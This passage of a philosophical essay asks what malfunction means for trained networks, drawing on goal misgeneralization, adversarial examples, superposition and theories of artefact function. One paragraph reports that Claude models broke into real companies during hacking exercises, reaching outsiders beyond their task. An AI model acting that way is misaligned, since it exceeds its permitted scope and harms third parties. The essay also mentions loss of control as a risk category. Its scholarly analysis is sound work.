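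Fodor and Massimo Piattelli-Palmarini later attacked this distinction. They argued that when two traits always occur together, natural selection cannot favour one over the other, because it has no mind to consider cases that never arose. Sober defended the distinction in 2010. Whoever is right about evolution, the missing cases are easy to supply for CoinRun, because the reward rule is written down and anyone can run the game with the coin moved. The agent then still earns the reward for touching the coin, but not for reaching the end of the level.

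By Sober's test, there was selection both for getting the coin and for going right. Unlike a ball's colour, which has no effect on its fall, going right contributed to the reward, because it was how the agent reached the coin. In the same way, pumping helped ancestral hearts to spread by circulating blood. The test does exclude free riders such as reaching the wall beside the coin, which earned nothing and was not a means to anything that did.

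Neander, like Fagerberg and Garson, prefers to identify an item's function with its most immediate effect, which would make going right the agent's function. If more remote effects can also be functions, the agent can be said to have two, going right and reaching the coin. When the coin moves, the agent performs the first and fails to perform the second. This description seems the most accurate, since the selection history supports both functions.

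Sober's test does not help with the mouse trained on a yellow diagonal line, because the reward favoured neither the colour nor the shape, and no rule set a reward for a yellow gem or a red line. Neander's approach might still help, since the mouse's preference for the yellow gem suggests that it had become more sensitive to yellow than to lines.

### Looking inside the maze agent

If a network's function depends on what the network is sensitive to, examining its internals should help identify that function. *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* provides the best such evidence for a misgeneralizing agent. It studies the mouse whose cheese was always in a top-right region during training.

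The researchers examined a layer about halfway through the network. It has 128 channels, each a 16-by-16 grid of numbers that roughly corresponds to the maze, and they picked out by eye 11 that seemed to follow the cheese. To check, they replaced the activity in those channels with activity recorded in a different maze, and looked at the mouse's most likely move at the point where the routes to the cheese and the corner divide. That move changed in 40% of cases when the cheese was in a different place in the other maze, compared with 11% when it was in the same place. The channels therefore affect the mouse's choices mainly, but not entirely, through the position of the cheese. The researchers could often send the mouse to a chosen spot by changing just one of the layer's 32,768 numbers.

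They also found that the mouse's tendencies to go to the cheese and to the corner were partly separate. Subtracting one pattern of activity made the mouse less likely to go to the cheese, adding another made it more likely to go to the corner, and the two changes did not cancel out when combined. How near the cheese was also mattered. In about 5,000 mazes, three measures of distance predicted whether the mouse would reach the cheese with 82.4% accuracy, compared with 71.4% for always guessing that it would.

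Selection could plausibly explain this behaviour. During training, heading for the corner brought the mouse most of the way, but the cheese could be on any open square of the region, so tracking it helped with the last few steps. Training could have favoured each mechanism for its own contribution. If so, when the cheese is far from the corner, the mouse may miss it without any of its parts failing, because both mechanisms do what training favoured them for and the pull of the corner is stronger.

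However, the experiments examined only the finished network, and functions depend on history. A channel that tracks cheese now may have persisted for some other reason. Researchers could investigate this by saving copies of the network throughout training, disabling the channels in each copy, and checking whether the mouse earned less reward in the training mazes.

Even a full history of the parts would not settle the function of the whole. Millikan could accept all these findings and still hold that a signal steering the mouse to the corner means "cheese that way", because the cheese had to be that way for the signal to earn reward. A contributor to the online discussion *Misrepresentation as a Barrier for Interp (Part I)* makes a similar point about a person who mistakes a cow at night for a horse. If night-time cows regularly set off the person's "horse" state, we cannot determine by measuring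 the state more precisely whether it means "a horse" and is wrong, or means "a horse, or a cow at night" and is right.

### Adversarial examples as features

Image classifiers have a stranger weakness that at first looks much more like a malfunction. An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered slightly to make a network misclassify it. In a famous case, a network correctly labels a picture of a panda, then labels it a gibbon after a change that people cannot see. Researchers generally regarded such errors as aberrations that might come from random quirks of the training set.

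Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, argued that many of these errors result from patterns that really do help to predict the label. Suppose there are two classes, with labels *y* = +1 and *y* = −1. A feature *f* is any rule that turns a picture *x* into a number, scaled so that its average is zero. It is useful if it tends to agree with the label:

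E[*y* · *f*(*x*)] ≥ ρ, for some ρ > 0

It is robustly useful if it still tends to agree after an adversary has made the most damaging permitted change δ to each picture:

E[min over δ of *y* · *f*(*x* + δ)] ≥ γ, for some γ > 0

A feature that predicts the label, but not reliably under adversarial changes to the input, is useful but non-robust. Ordinary training doesn't distinguish such features from robust ones, because only usefulness affects the loss. It therefore doesn't favor an animal's ears over a faint texture that predicts the label equally well.

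To test this, Ilyas and colleagues used CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes. They chose a new class for each photograph, altered the photograph almost invisibly until a trained network assigned it to that class, and labelled it with that class. A picture of a dog might be labelled "cat", for example. They then trained a new network on these apparently mislabelled pictures and tested it on unaltered photographs with correct labels.

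| How they chose the new class | Accuracy on ordinary CIFAR-10 photographs |
|---|---|
| No change (normal training) | 95.3% |
| At random | 63.3% |
| By a fixed rule, such as every dog becoming a cat | 43.7% |

Guessing would be right 10% of the time. The result for the fixed rule is more striking because under that rule the visible features consistently pointed to the wrong answer. A network that learned to call anything with a dog's ears and tail a cat would do worse than guessing on ordinary photographs. The network must have learned from something in the invisible alterations that also occurs in unaltered pictures.

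If this is right, the altered panda is like the frog's pellet. Training favoured weights that responded to certain faint patterns because those responses produced correct labels. On Neander's approach, a network that responds to the same patterns in an altered picture is performing its function. On Millikan's approach, a sound network fails to perform its function because the attacker has broken the link between the patterns and the animals on which its past success depended. As with CoinRun, neither approach implies a malfunction.

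### Adversarial examples as bugs

Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, showed that this cannot be the whole story. Adversarial examples made for one network often fool others, as one would expect if all the networks had learned the same useful patterns. Nakkiran set out to make examples that would fool only one. He searched for alterations that lowered

L(*f*, *x*, wrong label) + average of L(*fᵢ*, *x*, true label)

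where L is the loss, *f* is the target network and the *fᵢ* are ten other networks trained on the same task. A low total means that the altered picture fools the target while the other ten still classify it correctly.

These examples fooled the target network 98.6% of the time, almost as often as standard ones. But a newly trained network made the same error on only 0.8% of them, compared with 52.1% of standard ones. A new network also learned nothing useful from them. When Nakkiran repeated the relabelling experiment with a fixed rule, training on standard examples gave 23.7% accuracy on ordinary photographs, while training on his gave 2.5%. Ilyas and colleagues replied that they had never claimed that every adversarial example comes from useful features, and that the failure of these examples to transfer supported their explanation of why others do.

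In Nakkiran's simplest demonstration, a network has to tell black squares from white ones. The pictures contain a little random noise, and 10% of the labels are wrong. On a scale where black is −1 and white is +1, a simple rule could withstand a change of 0.9 to every pixel. Nakkiran trained a network until it matched 99.9% of the training labels, including the wrong ones. A change of 0.01 then reversed its answer for almost every test picture, even though the random noise in the training pictures had been up to ten times larger.

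Of all these cases, this comes closest to a malfunction, because the network had been robust earlier. When Nakkiran stopped training after one pass through the pictures, the network withstood deliberate attacks, but it lost that ability with further training. Yet "bug" here means only that the weakness belongs to the classifier and not to the data. Training favoured the later weights because they matched the wrong labels, and their fragility elsewhere was a by-product. Training hadn't favoured the earlier weights for resisting deliberate attacks either, since it involved only random noise. The fragility therefore seems better described as an accidental effect than as a malfunction, although the network would certainly be more useful without it.

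Later work has also cast doubt on how real the useful patterns are. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2023) tested non-robust features in networks that learn without labels, for example by filling in hidden parts of pictures. Features that had worked well for ordinary classifiers worked poorly in these networks, and the paper concluded that they are more like shortcuts peculiar to one way of training. This weakens the claim that such features are important patterns in the world, but not the claim that training selected for responding to them. The cow-and-camel network's use of grass was also a shortcut, and it is part of the reason the network persisted in its present form.

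### Artefacts

The philosopher Cameron Buckner argued in *Understanding Adversarial Examples Requires a Theory of Artefacts for Deep Learning* (2020) that some of these features may be artefacts, a third category besides real patterns and random noise. Artefacts are systematic patterns that arise from the interaction between an instrument and the world. For example, a train's horn seems to drop in pitch as the train passes. The horn itself hasn't changed, but the drop isn't noise either, and someone who understands its origin can use it to work out the train's speed.

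Buckner's closest comparison is with the Gibbs phenomenon. Engineers often approximate a signal by adding smooth waves together. Where the signal jumps, the sum overshoots, and adding more waves narrows the overshoot without removing it. The overshoot reliably shows where the jump is but distorts the signal's strength, so it could help someone time a patient's heartbeat but mislead someone measuring its voltage to set a pacemaker. Buckner concludes that if "artefact" means an undesirable error, whether something counts as an artefact may depend on the purpose.

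An artefact may or may not have a function, because "artefact" describes where a pattern comes from, while a function depends on why the pattern persists. Suppose an early layer of a network produces something like an overshoot at the edges of objects. If later layers come to rely on the overshoot and so label more pictures correctly, training will favour the weights that produce it, and producing it becomes part of those weights' function. If nothing relies on the overshoot, it is an accidental effect.

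Since 2020, researchers have found a mechanism that could produce such artefacts. Networks often represent more features than they have dimensions available, which is known as superposition. Each feature corresponds to a direction in the space of the network's activity, and when there are too many directions they cannot all be at right angles. The network's reading of feature *j* is then

*aⱼ* + the sum over every other feature *i* of *aᵢ*(*vᵢ* · *vⱼ*)

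where *aⱼ* is how strongly feature *j* is really present and *vᵢ* · *vⱼ* measures how far the directions of the two features overlap. The sum is interference. It usually stays small because few features are present in any one picture, but an attacker can nudge many of them at once so that the overlaps add up.

In *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025) tested this in small networks whose features they knew in advance. The alterations that attacks found had similarities of 0.92 to 0.97 with the predicted ones, where 1 is a perfect match and random alterations score about 0. As separately trained networks arranged their features more similarly, the proportion of attacks that transferred between them rose from 5% to 98%. Attacks can therefore transfer because networks pack their features alike, even if the alteration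 is not a useful pattern. The researchers think superposition is sufficient for this kind of vulnerability but not necessary.

Superposition offers another explanation of the relabelling experiment. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (Gorton and Lewis, 2025) suggests that an invisible alteration activates a mixture of useful features that interfere with one another, and that a new network can learn something about those features from the mixture. If this is right, the new network's success does not show that the altered panda image contains a faint but genuine sign of a gibbon.

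The two explanations may be connected. In *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?*, Elimadi (2026) trained small networks to compress 100 features into 20 units and then reconstruct them. Thirty strong features represented robust ones, and 70 faint features represented non-robust ones. Networks trained partly on adversarial examples dropped exactly the 70 faint features in all four conditions, while ordinary training kept all 100 in two of those conditions. Dropping non-robust features leaves fewer features to share the units, which reduces interference. But the faint features were only a thirtieth as strong as the others, so the result may be better evidence about faintness than about the subtle patterns in photographs.

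Whether the network is performing its function when it labels the altered panda a gibbon depends on which explanation is right. If it is responding to a faint pattern that training selected it for using, then on Neander's approach it is performing its function. If the answer "gibbon" comes from interference, it is an accidental effect of an arrangement that lets the network represent more features than it otherwise could. The human throat is a similar compromise. Food and air share part of the same passage, so a person with a healthy throat can choke.

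## Malfunction judged by the purposes of designers and users

Engineers build image classifiers for a purpose, whereas nobody designed the human throat. If the engineers wanted pandas labelled as pandas, labelling one "gibbon" is a failure, whether the error comes from a faint pattern or from interference. Engineers who judge the network this way treat it like a hammer or a set of brakes, and apply a standard that comes from people rather than from its training history.

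Philosophers disagree about which people, and which facts about them, determine an artefact's function. *A Trustworthiness-based Metaphysics of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2025) lists the main views. The function may depend on the designers' intentions, the users' practices and goals, the artefact's role in a larger system (as with a spam filter in an email program), or its history of selection and use. These views nearly always assign the same function to a hammer, but they can assign different functions to a trained network, because people decide what the network is for but training determines what it does.

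### Baker's definition

Lynne Rudder Baker held that every artefact has an intended function and that anything with an intended function can malfunction. Baker (2009), in *The Metaphysics of Malfunction*, offers a definition as a first attempt. An artefact malfunctions if and only if

- (a) it does not do what its makers intended it to do, although doing so is physically possible; and
- (b) this happens while a competent operator is trying to use it for that purpose, in conditions that its makers designed it for.

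If a driver presses the brake pedal and the car keeps its speed, the brakes have malfunctioned.

The requirement of physical possibility excludes perpetual motion machines and magic amulets. These always fail, but Baker would not say that they malfunction, because nothing could do what their makers intended. The same applies to a network trained to predict fair lottery draws, and to a classifier whose makers intend it to label every photograph correctly, including those too blurred to show which animal is in them. The requirement must be that some device could perform the function, even if this one cannot in its present state. Otherwise nothing broken could malfunction. Labelling a clear photograph of a cow on a beach meets the requirement.

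Baker requires a competent operator because a computer is not malfunctioning if it does nothing useful for a two-year-old. Likewise, someone who feeds X-rays to the cow-and-camel network has not discovered a malfunction. The operator must also be trying to use the artefact for its intended function, which excludes many users who attack chatbots. This requirement need not exclude Langosco and colleagues, who moved the coin to see whether the CoinRun agent would miss it. A mechanic who tests a car's brakes also wants to know whether they will fail, and finds out by trying to stop the car.

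The conditions for which the makers designed the artefact matter most for off-distribution failure. A car that has run out of petrol is not malfunctioning, because its makers did not intend it to run without petrol. Millikan's Normal conditions are those that explain past successes, whereas Baker's are those the makers had in mind, which can be much broader than the training data. If the engineers meant the cow-and-camel network to work on any clear photograph, including one taken on a beach, then the wrong label "camel" is a malfunction. If they built it to sort cattle in meadows and said so in its manual, the same weights giving the same wrong label to a tourist's beach photograph are not malfunctioning, just as the car without petrol is not.

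Often the engineers will never have thought about beaches. Baker's petrol example suggests that unspoken expectations count, since few designers consciously decide that a car need not run on an empty tank. But such expectations can be hard to identify. The engineers may have assumed that a cow detector works wherever there are cows, although the photographs they collected suit a narrower use. Deciding what they designed the network for may then be as hard as deciding which features of its training data are Normal conditions, though it helps that one can ask the engineers.

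Baker counts poor design as a source of malfunction, alongside poorly chosen materials, defective materials and damage. Her example is the Ford Pinto, whose petrol tank exploded on impact. A Pinto could match its blueprint exactly and still be defective. Her view differs greatly from the selected-effects theory, under which the intact cow-and-camel network is not defective. By Baker's standard, the network could have been defective since its training ended.

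The definition seems too broad in counting every failure in suitable conditions as a malfunction. Floridi, Fresco and Primiero (2015) point out in *On malfunctioning software* that an anti-aircraft missile in perfect order can still miss. They would call the missile faulty only if it was unable to hit the kind of target it was built for.

*Malfunctioning Artifacts* (Toyoshima and Jansen, 2025) restates Ludger Jansen's distinction between having a malfunction and malfunctioning. An object *has a malfunction* if it lacks the disposition to do its job in the relevant situation, and it *is malfunctioning* if it is in that situation and does not do its job. A car with a fuel-soaked ignition plug has a malfunction all night in the garage, and is malfunctioning when its owner tries to start it. The missile that misses is malfunctioning without having a malfunction. If the engineers intended the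 cow-and-camel network to work on pictures of beaches, it has a malfunction before anyone shows it one, and they would most like to find out at that stage.

Baker argues that things can depend on minds and still be real. Debts exist, although nobody could be in debt in a world without beliefs and intentions. In the same way, Baker says, the malfunction that destroyed the space shuttle Columbia in 2003 was as much a part of the world as the shuttle was. This is a good defence of malfunction in artefacts against the objection that talk of malfunction merely describes people's disappointment, as Davies says of diseased hearts. But the standard in Baker's account still comes from people, so the defence doesn't support the claim that training alone can make a network supposed to do something.

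### Dysfunction and misfunction

Floridi and colleagues divide malfunction into two kinds. An artefact *dysfunctions* if it performs its function less reliably or less effectively than one can justifiably expect of its type. A starter motor with a few missing teeth is unreliable because it fails whenever the gap lines up with the flywheel. A cracked windscreen wiper is ineffective because it always leaves streaks.

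An artefact *misfunctions* if it does its job but has a harmful side effect that it need not have. One model of camera took good pictures but overheated and could burn the photographer. For a whole type of artefact to misfunction, three conditions must hold:

1. using artefacts of the type typically produces the side effect;
2. the side effect is a reason not to use them; and
3. a comparable type with the same function, and without that side effect, is possible in principle.

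Because of the last condition, Floridi and colleagues do not count the exhaust fumes of ordinary petrol cars as a misfunction, since burning petrol unavoidably produces fumes. They add that this judgment may change as cleaner vehicles become widely available at similar prices.

Floridi and colleagues treat the requirement that a camera not burn anyone as a constraint on how it performs its function of taking pictures, not as part of that function. Including the requirement in the function would make the overheating a dysfunction, but they object that the list of such requirements would never end, since a camera should also not emit smoke, make distracting noises or interfere with other appliances.

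This distinction suits general-purpose models well. When Claude models broke into real companies during hacking exercises, their task was to find a hidden piece of information, and leaving outsiders alone was a constraint on how they were to do it. A later model behaved better. On the selected-effects theory that is no evidence of malfunction, but it is relevant here because it suggests that much of the harm was avoidable.

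The agent that hoarded keys also seems to misfunction, since it opened chests but wasted time on keys it did not need. The CoinRun agent's job was to get the coin, so when it runs past the coin, it is failing to do its job rather than doing it with an unwelcome side effect. If this is a malfunction at all, it must be a dysfunction.

### Why software might be unable to dysfunction

However, Floridi and colleagues argue that software cannot dysfunction, and their argument seems to cover networks too. To say that a starter motor dysfunctions is to compare it with other motors of its type. But all copies of a program contain the same instructions, so if one copy does worse than the rest, the hardware must be responsible. They find it debatable whether the software itself malfunctions when a scratch on a disc has corrupted one of its instructions. The cow classifier with one flipped digit is a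 case of this kind.

Floridi and colleagues consider an error that every copy of a program shares to be a mistake in the design. Suppose a programmer means to write a program that multiplies two numbers but accidentally writes one that adds them. In their view, we should judge the program by whether it adds correctly, which it does, and only the programmer has made an error. They give a real example from 2008, when an update to the online game EVE Online used the same file name as a file that Windows needed to start up, and several thousand computers could no longer start. Every copy of the update would have done the same, so there was no normal copy to compare with a faulty one.

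They allow that a type of software can misfunction in a loose sense, if it has a side effect that a comparable program lacks. If Microsoft Word restarted whenever someone performed a certain sequence of steps and a rival word processor did not, Word would misfunction by comparison. But they say that software still has functions, and that Millikan was therefore wrong to claim that anything in a functional category must be capable of being defective.

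The argument depends on how people write software. For example, a programmer starts from a specification (find the factorial of a whole number), defines a function from whole numbers to whole numbers, designs an algorithm, and writes it in a programming language. The programmer can check each step against the one before. Nobody writes a network's weights this way. *Introduction to Neural Network Verification* (2021) says that people use deep learning for tasks such as recognising cats because they cannot define those tasks mathematically. No one can therefore prove that a network recognises cats correctly, but engineers can often state particular properties it should have, such as that making a picture slightly brighter never changes its label.

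A task that nobody can define mathematically can still have a standard. Engineers can recognise that "camel" is the wrong answer for a picture of a cow even if they cannot write down what makes it a picture of a cow. But they lack the written design by which Floridi and colleagues want to judge the software.

Treating the weights themselves as the design would mean that no artefact could ever fail. Whatever the network does with the beach photograph is what those weights make it do, but a collapsing bridge also does what any bridge with its structure would do under that load. The multiplication example already has this weakness, because it takes the program's function from what the programmer wrote and ignores what the programmer wanted it for.

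The design more plausibly lies in what the engineers did choose, such as the training program and the photographs. The beach error would then be a design error, made by collecting no pictures of cows on sand. This fits the argument well enough, except that training also depends on chance. Suppose the engineers run the same training program ten times on a varied set of photographs, changing only the random starting weights. Nine of the resulting networks label beach cows correctly, and the tenth relies on grass and gets them wrong. By Floridi and colleagues' definition, the tenth dysfunctions because it is less reliable than one could expect of a network from that program, although no hardware failed and nobody made a different decision about it.

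They could reply that each of the ten networks is a separate type because its weights differ, and that whether something dysfunctions depends on which type one compares it with. They accept that an artefact can belong to several types at once. But a company that sold all ten as the same product would naturally compare them with one another, as a car maker compares cars from one assembly line. Trained networks can therefore dysfunction in a way that copies of a written program cannot.

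### Whose mistake a design error is

Fresco and Primiero's *Miscomputation* (2013) classifies the ways in which computing systems in general go wrong, and holds that malfunction, as philosophers of artefacts use the word, is only one of them. It attributes errors of functioning to the system and errors of design to whoever designed it, but counts both as miscomputation.

Joe Dewhurst objected in 2014 that a design error is not a miscomputation. *There Is No Such Thing As Miscomputation* (Dewhurst 2020) restates and extends the argument. A computing mechanism transforms strings of digits according to a rule that its physical structure embodies, and it has no access to its designer's intentions. If it follows that rule, it computes correctly, even if someone gave it the wrong rule.

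Dewhurst now says the same of physical faults. An AND gate should output 1 only if both its inputs are 1. A change in its sensitivity to voltage may make it behave as an OR gate, which outputs 1 if either input is 1. Dewhurst accepts that the gate is a malfunctioning component but denies that it miscomputes, because it correctly follows the rule its new structure embodies.

Dewhurst also compares design errors with mismatch, using an example from Garson. A child in an abusive home may become aggressive to cope, and doctors may diagnose a disorder when the child later behaves the same way in a safe place. The comparison works better for trained networks than for ordinary programs, because the cow-and-camel network suited the photographs it was trained on, while the program that adds when it should multiply never suited any task its programmer had in mind.

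Much of the disagreement is about the word "computation". Chris Tucker distinguishes what a mechanism is supposed to compute, which depends on its designers' intentions or its history of selection, from what it actually computes, which depends only on its structure. For Tucker, a miscomputation is a difference between the two. Dewhurst accepts that such differences explain what people usually call miscomputation, but would use "computation" only for what the mechanism actually does. Both views imply that the network in the beach cow example did its arithmetic correctly and gave an answer its makers did not want.

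Neither view settles whether the classifier, as an artefact, malfunctioned. It may have malfunctioned even if its designers are to blame. Ford's engineers designed the Pinto's tank, yet Baker counts the design as a source of the car's malfunctions. Floridi and colleagues consider a type of pen that writes badly on most paper. They deny that such a pen dysfunctions, because it writes as well as one can expect of its type, but they are also reluctant to say that it functions properly. Many people would call the pen defective, and could say the same of a cow detector that works only on grass.

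### Deployment functions and the parts of a network

Intentions are harder to use as a standard for the parts of a network. *A Mechanistic Explanatory Strategy for XAI* (2024) treats networks as mechanisms defined by their purposes, and argues that judging whether a network fulfils its purpose requires taking it apart to see what each component contributes. But Hurshman argued in 2024 that the components of opaque networks have no functions derived from intentions, because engineers lack the necessary beliefs about how those components work. Nobody intended any particular one of the 128 channels in a layer of the maze agent to do anything, whereas a watchmaker intends the spring to drive the hands.

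A 2026 conference abstract, *Doing without etiological functions in AI metasemantics*, replies to Hurshman by proposing "deployment functions". An AI system has the deployment function of doing X if people design, deploy or use it to do X. A chatbot that a company deploys to answer factual questions has the function of answering them, even if it was trained only to predict the next token. A component has the function of doing F if it contributes to the system's function by doing F, even if nobody knows the component exists.

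The abstract's example is Roman concrete, which is unusually durable in seawater. Certain minerals in it form tiny plate-like structures that resist fracture. The Romans could not have known this, but they wanted concrete that would withstand the sea. According to the abstract, the minerals' function was to form these structures, because that was how they contributed to what the Romans wanted.

The example answers Hurshman's point about ignorance, but it is weaker evidence that history is irrelevant. Roman builders may have kept using the recipe because their harbours lasted. If they did, Garson could assign the minerals the same function by appealing to retention. A better test is a network that people now use for something its training did not favour.

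Suppose a state inside a text-predicting model tracks what people usually write on a topic, and a company then deploys the model to answer factual questions. On Coelho Mollo and Millière's view, the state represents the facts only if training selected it for tracking them. If training selected it only for tracking what people write, it performs its function when it leads the model to repeat a popular falsehood. If the company's purpose determines the state's function instead, the state is supposed to track the facts, and it misrepresents them when it leads the model to repeat the falsehood. *Doing without etiological functions in AI metasemantics* favors the second description, because researchers who study a model's internals usually want to explain how well it does its present job. This is a good reason for engineers to think in terms of functions set by deployment, but it doesn't show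 that training confers no functions.

Deployment functions also face Cummins's problem with broken hearts, since a component that stops contributing should lose its function. According to the abstract, a component malfunctions when it fails to make its *characteristic* contribution, so we need a way to tell which contribution is characteristic. We can compare a corrupted copy of a network with intact copies, but a network that misgeneralized from the start may have no such comparison.

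The maze agent, for example, has channels that track the cheese and a partly separate tendency to head for the corner. If someone deploys the agent to find cheese anywhere in the maze, the corner tendency often gets in the way. That tendency never helped the agent find cheese far from the corner, so doing so is not its function. The agent therefore falls short of its purpose although none of its parts malfunctions. Ordinary artefacts can fail this way too. Floridi and colleagues describe a gas oven that scorched the floor beneath it because its makers had not installed an adequate heat shield. None of the oven's existing parts had failed.

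Philosophers of artefacts often distinguish *design functions*, which designers give an artefact, from *use functions*, which are whatever people use it for. Deployment functions are very easy to acquire because they can come from use alone. If a farmer points the meadow classifier at a beach, the classifier immediately has the function of labelling beach cows and is bad at it. Floridi and colleagues would object that a telephone which makes a poor doorstop is not a malfunctioning doorstop. Similarly, a missile built for slow aircraft doesn't malfunction when it cannot catch a modern jet fighter.

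A missile or telephone seems to malfunction only when it fails to perform a function it was designed for. This restriction is harder to apply to general-purpose language models, because their developers expect customers to find new uses for them. If a developer advertises a model as able to help with almost anything, a request the developer didn't foresee may still be within the conditions the model was designed for.

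### Users' goals and imposed ends

In *Rethinking Functions*, Dong and Piccinini defend a *goal-contribution account*, on which a trait's function is what it regularly contributes to the organism's biological goals, such as survival and reproduction. An artefact's function is what it regularly contributes to its users' goals, even if someone made it by accident. The account doesn't depend on selection history or require a designer. This suits networks, because engineers often discover what a network is useful for only after training it.

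Dong and Piccinini account for malfunction by looking at what an item does when it contributes. They consider a pneumonia pandemic that stops most people's lungs from oxygenating blood. Oxygenating blood is still the function of lungs, because that is what lungs do when they help anyone survive. By the same reasoning, if a faulty update damaged every copy of the cow classifier, labelling cows would still be the classifier's function.

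Fabian Hundertmark, a critic of the account, poses a dilemma. If no item of the type ever has to produce the effect, items will have functions that they could never perform. A womb, for example, would have the function of releasing eggs, because doing so would be useful. If some items do have to produce it, the pandemic is a problem again. The second option seems better for networks, since copies that worked before the update could count. But the account would then treat misgeneralization much as the selected-effects theory does. The cow-and-camel network has never labelled a cow on a beach correctly, so doing so is not one of its functions, even if its users want it to be. On Baker's account it is one, because that account requires only that the designers intended the network to do this.

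*An Aristotelian Ontology of Instrumental Goals* (Fourie, 2025) places less weight on the contrast between training and intention. For Aristotle, an oak has its own source of growth, while a bed is for sleeping on only because people make and use it for that. A bed burns because it is made of wood, not because it is a bed. Fourie treats AI systems as artefacts whose ends people impose through design, training and deployment. Computer hardware is the material for computing infrastructure, infrastructure for trained models, and models for services such as chatbots. People can impose different ends at each level, and these ends can conflict.

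This describes goal misgeneralization neatly. The CoinRun agent succeeds as a product of its training and fails as a coin collector, just as a burning bed fails as a bed while its wood behaves as wood does. But it is a stretch to say that anyone *imposed* the end of going right, because the designers chose the reward and the levels, not that the agent should go right whatever happened to the coin. Fourie also allows for behaviour that arises by chance when training, user requests and surroundings combine, and going right might be behaviour of that kind instead. Either way, the question remains whether an end that training produced and nobody chose can set a standard for the network.

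### What officials call a malfunction

Officials generally use "malfunction" in a way that fits the standard of intended purposes. The European Union's AI Act defines a serious incident as "an incident or malfunctioning of an AI system" that leads directly or indirectly to certain harms, such as a death or serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure. Because the definition also covers incidents, a harm can qualify even if nothing malfunctioned. The Act's list of definitions does not include malfunctioning, but it defines a system's *intended purpose* as the use for which the provider intends it, including the context and conditions of use, as described in the instructions, sales material and technical documentation. This is close to Baker's requirement about the conditions for which an artefact's makers designed it. An investigator could compare a system's behaviour with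 these documents without knowing what training favoured.

The *International AI Safety Report*, a review by a large group of experts, divides the risks of general-purpose AI into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks. Its second edition, from February 2026, lists both unreliable behaviour and loss of control under malfunctions. A system that escaped human control would probably be very capable, so this category does not require a loss of ability. The category is a sensible way to group risks that nobody intends, but it is not evidence that such a system would be defective by any standard other than people's purposes.

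The standards of training history and intended purpose agree about the corrupted copy and disagree most about misgeneralized goals. A competent system may still be doing what training favoured, so whether it stays competent matters when we judge it by its training history. Competence makes little difference to whether it serves its intended purpose, because an agent that skilfully runs past the coin still fails to collect it, as does one that stands still.

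| Case | Judged by training history | Judged by intended purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Corrupted copy: a flipped digit makes the classifier call meadow cows camels | Malfunction, if training gave the original a function. The copy cannot do what training favoured earlier versions for doing. | Malfunction through damage, for Baker. Floridi and colleagues would tend to blame the hardware. |
| Capability failure: a game-playing agent does nothing sensible after the screen's contrast changes | Non-performance by a sound network in conditions that are not Normal. | Malfunction if its makers designed it for such screens. Otherwise it is like a car without petrol. |
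| Misgeneralized goal: the CoinRun agent runs past a coin that someone has moved | Successful performance if its function is to go right, and non-performance if its function is to get the coin. Not a malfunction either way. | Malfunction through poor design, for Baker, if its makers meant it to get the coin wherever it was. For Floridi and colleagues, a design error and not a dysfunction, unless other agents from the same training program do better. |

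## New effects, new functions and malfunctions told apart

Suppose a game studio finds a use for the CoinRun agent's habit of running past the coin. Because the agent always heads for the far end, it can show whether a newly designed level can be crossed. Its makers wanted it to get coins, but the studio values its running to the end, and people might eventually say that the agent's function is to check levels.

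An item gains a novel function when an effect it was not previously selected for becomes one of its functions. Most new effects never become functions, and some behaviour that looks new is an old function performed in unfamiliar circumstances.

### Flippers, plates and sticky notes

Sea turtles have front flippers for swimming, but they also use them to dig when they lay eggs. Biologists call a trait that has taken on a new role an exaptation. Millikan (2002), in *Biofunctions*, proposes reserving the word for traits that help other traits perform their functions but do not have helping as their own function. The turtle's egg-laying behaviour relies on the flippers for digging, but swimming is why turtles have flippers. Similarly, the gaps between the bones of a baby's skull make birth easier, but reptiles and birds, which hatch from eggs, have them too.

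If turtles with flippers that dug better left more young, and such flippers spread for that reason, digging would become one of the flippers' functions. But a new use can change a trait without giving it a new function. Some birds line their nests with down from their own breasts, and probably grow thicker down as a result. Millikan thinks this probably happened because plucked birds get cold, so selection favoured thick down because it kept the parent warm. If so, warming the chicks is still not a function of the down.

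Beth Preston draws a similar distinction for artefacts, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on artefacts illustrates with a plate. The plate's proper function is to hold food, because people have kept making plates for that purpose. A plate can also catch the water under a potted plant or, stacked with others, press the moisture out of tofu. Preston calls these system functions and, like Cummins, bases them on what the plate contributes to some arrangement at the time.

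Something can malfunction only with respect to a proper function. Scheele (2006), in *Social Norms in Artefact Use*, points out that a car with a new, cleaner engine has lost some of its capacity to heat the planet, but nobody would say it is malfunctioning. A system function also doesn't become a proper function just because it is common. People routinely stand on chairs, but someone who falls off a swivel chair while changing a light bulb has only themselves to blame, whereas someone whose car won't start may blame the manufacturer. Scheele thinks a new use becomes the proper function when the relevant community accepts it, whatever the designer intended.

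Artiga recalls in *A Dual-Aspect Theory of Artifact Function* that Spencer Silver was trying to make a super-strong adhesive when he invented the glue for Post-it notes. In the laboratory, it was an accidental effect that the glue peeled off. If a chemist had used a dab of it to mark a page and then thrown the rest away, that would have been a one-off novel use. Peeling off became a novel function when the manufacturer kept making the glue because it peeled off. If a contaminated batch now stuck permanently, it would be malfunctioning, even though it would be closer to what Silver originally wanted.

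### A trait's first benefit

A useful trait has to appear before selection can favour it, just as the manufacturer had to make the glue before anyone could decide to make more of it. This is a problem for selected-effects theories. Dong and Piccinini's *Rethinking Biological Functions* gives the example of a bacterium with a mutation that lets it digest a new kind of sugar. On a selected-effects theory, digesting that sugar is not yet a function of the trait. Dong and Piccinini find this implausible, because the trait is already helping the bacterium to survive.

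In *Selection is Inescapable*, Hundertmark, Roloff and Bellazzi reply that new traits usually develop from older ones and inherit their functions. Early eyes were simple patches of light-detecting cells. When such a patch first folded inwards, it also gave some indication of the light's direction. They regard this as a beneficial side effect at first, because the folded patch's function was still to detect light. Once selection had favoured folded patches for indicating direction, doing so became their function. If an ability appeared from nowhere, they would call it a lucky accident.

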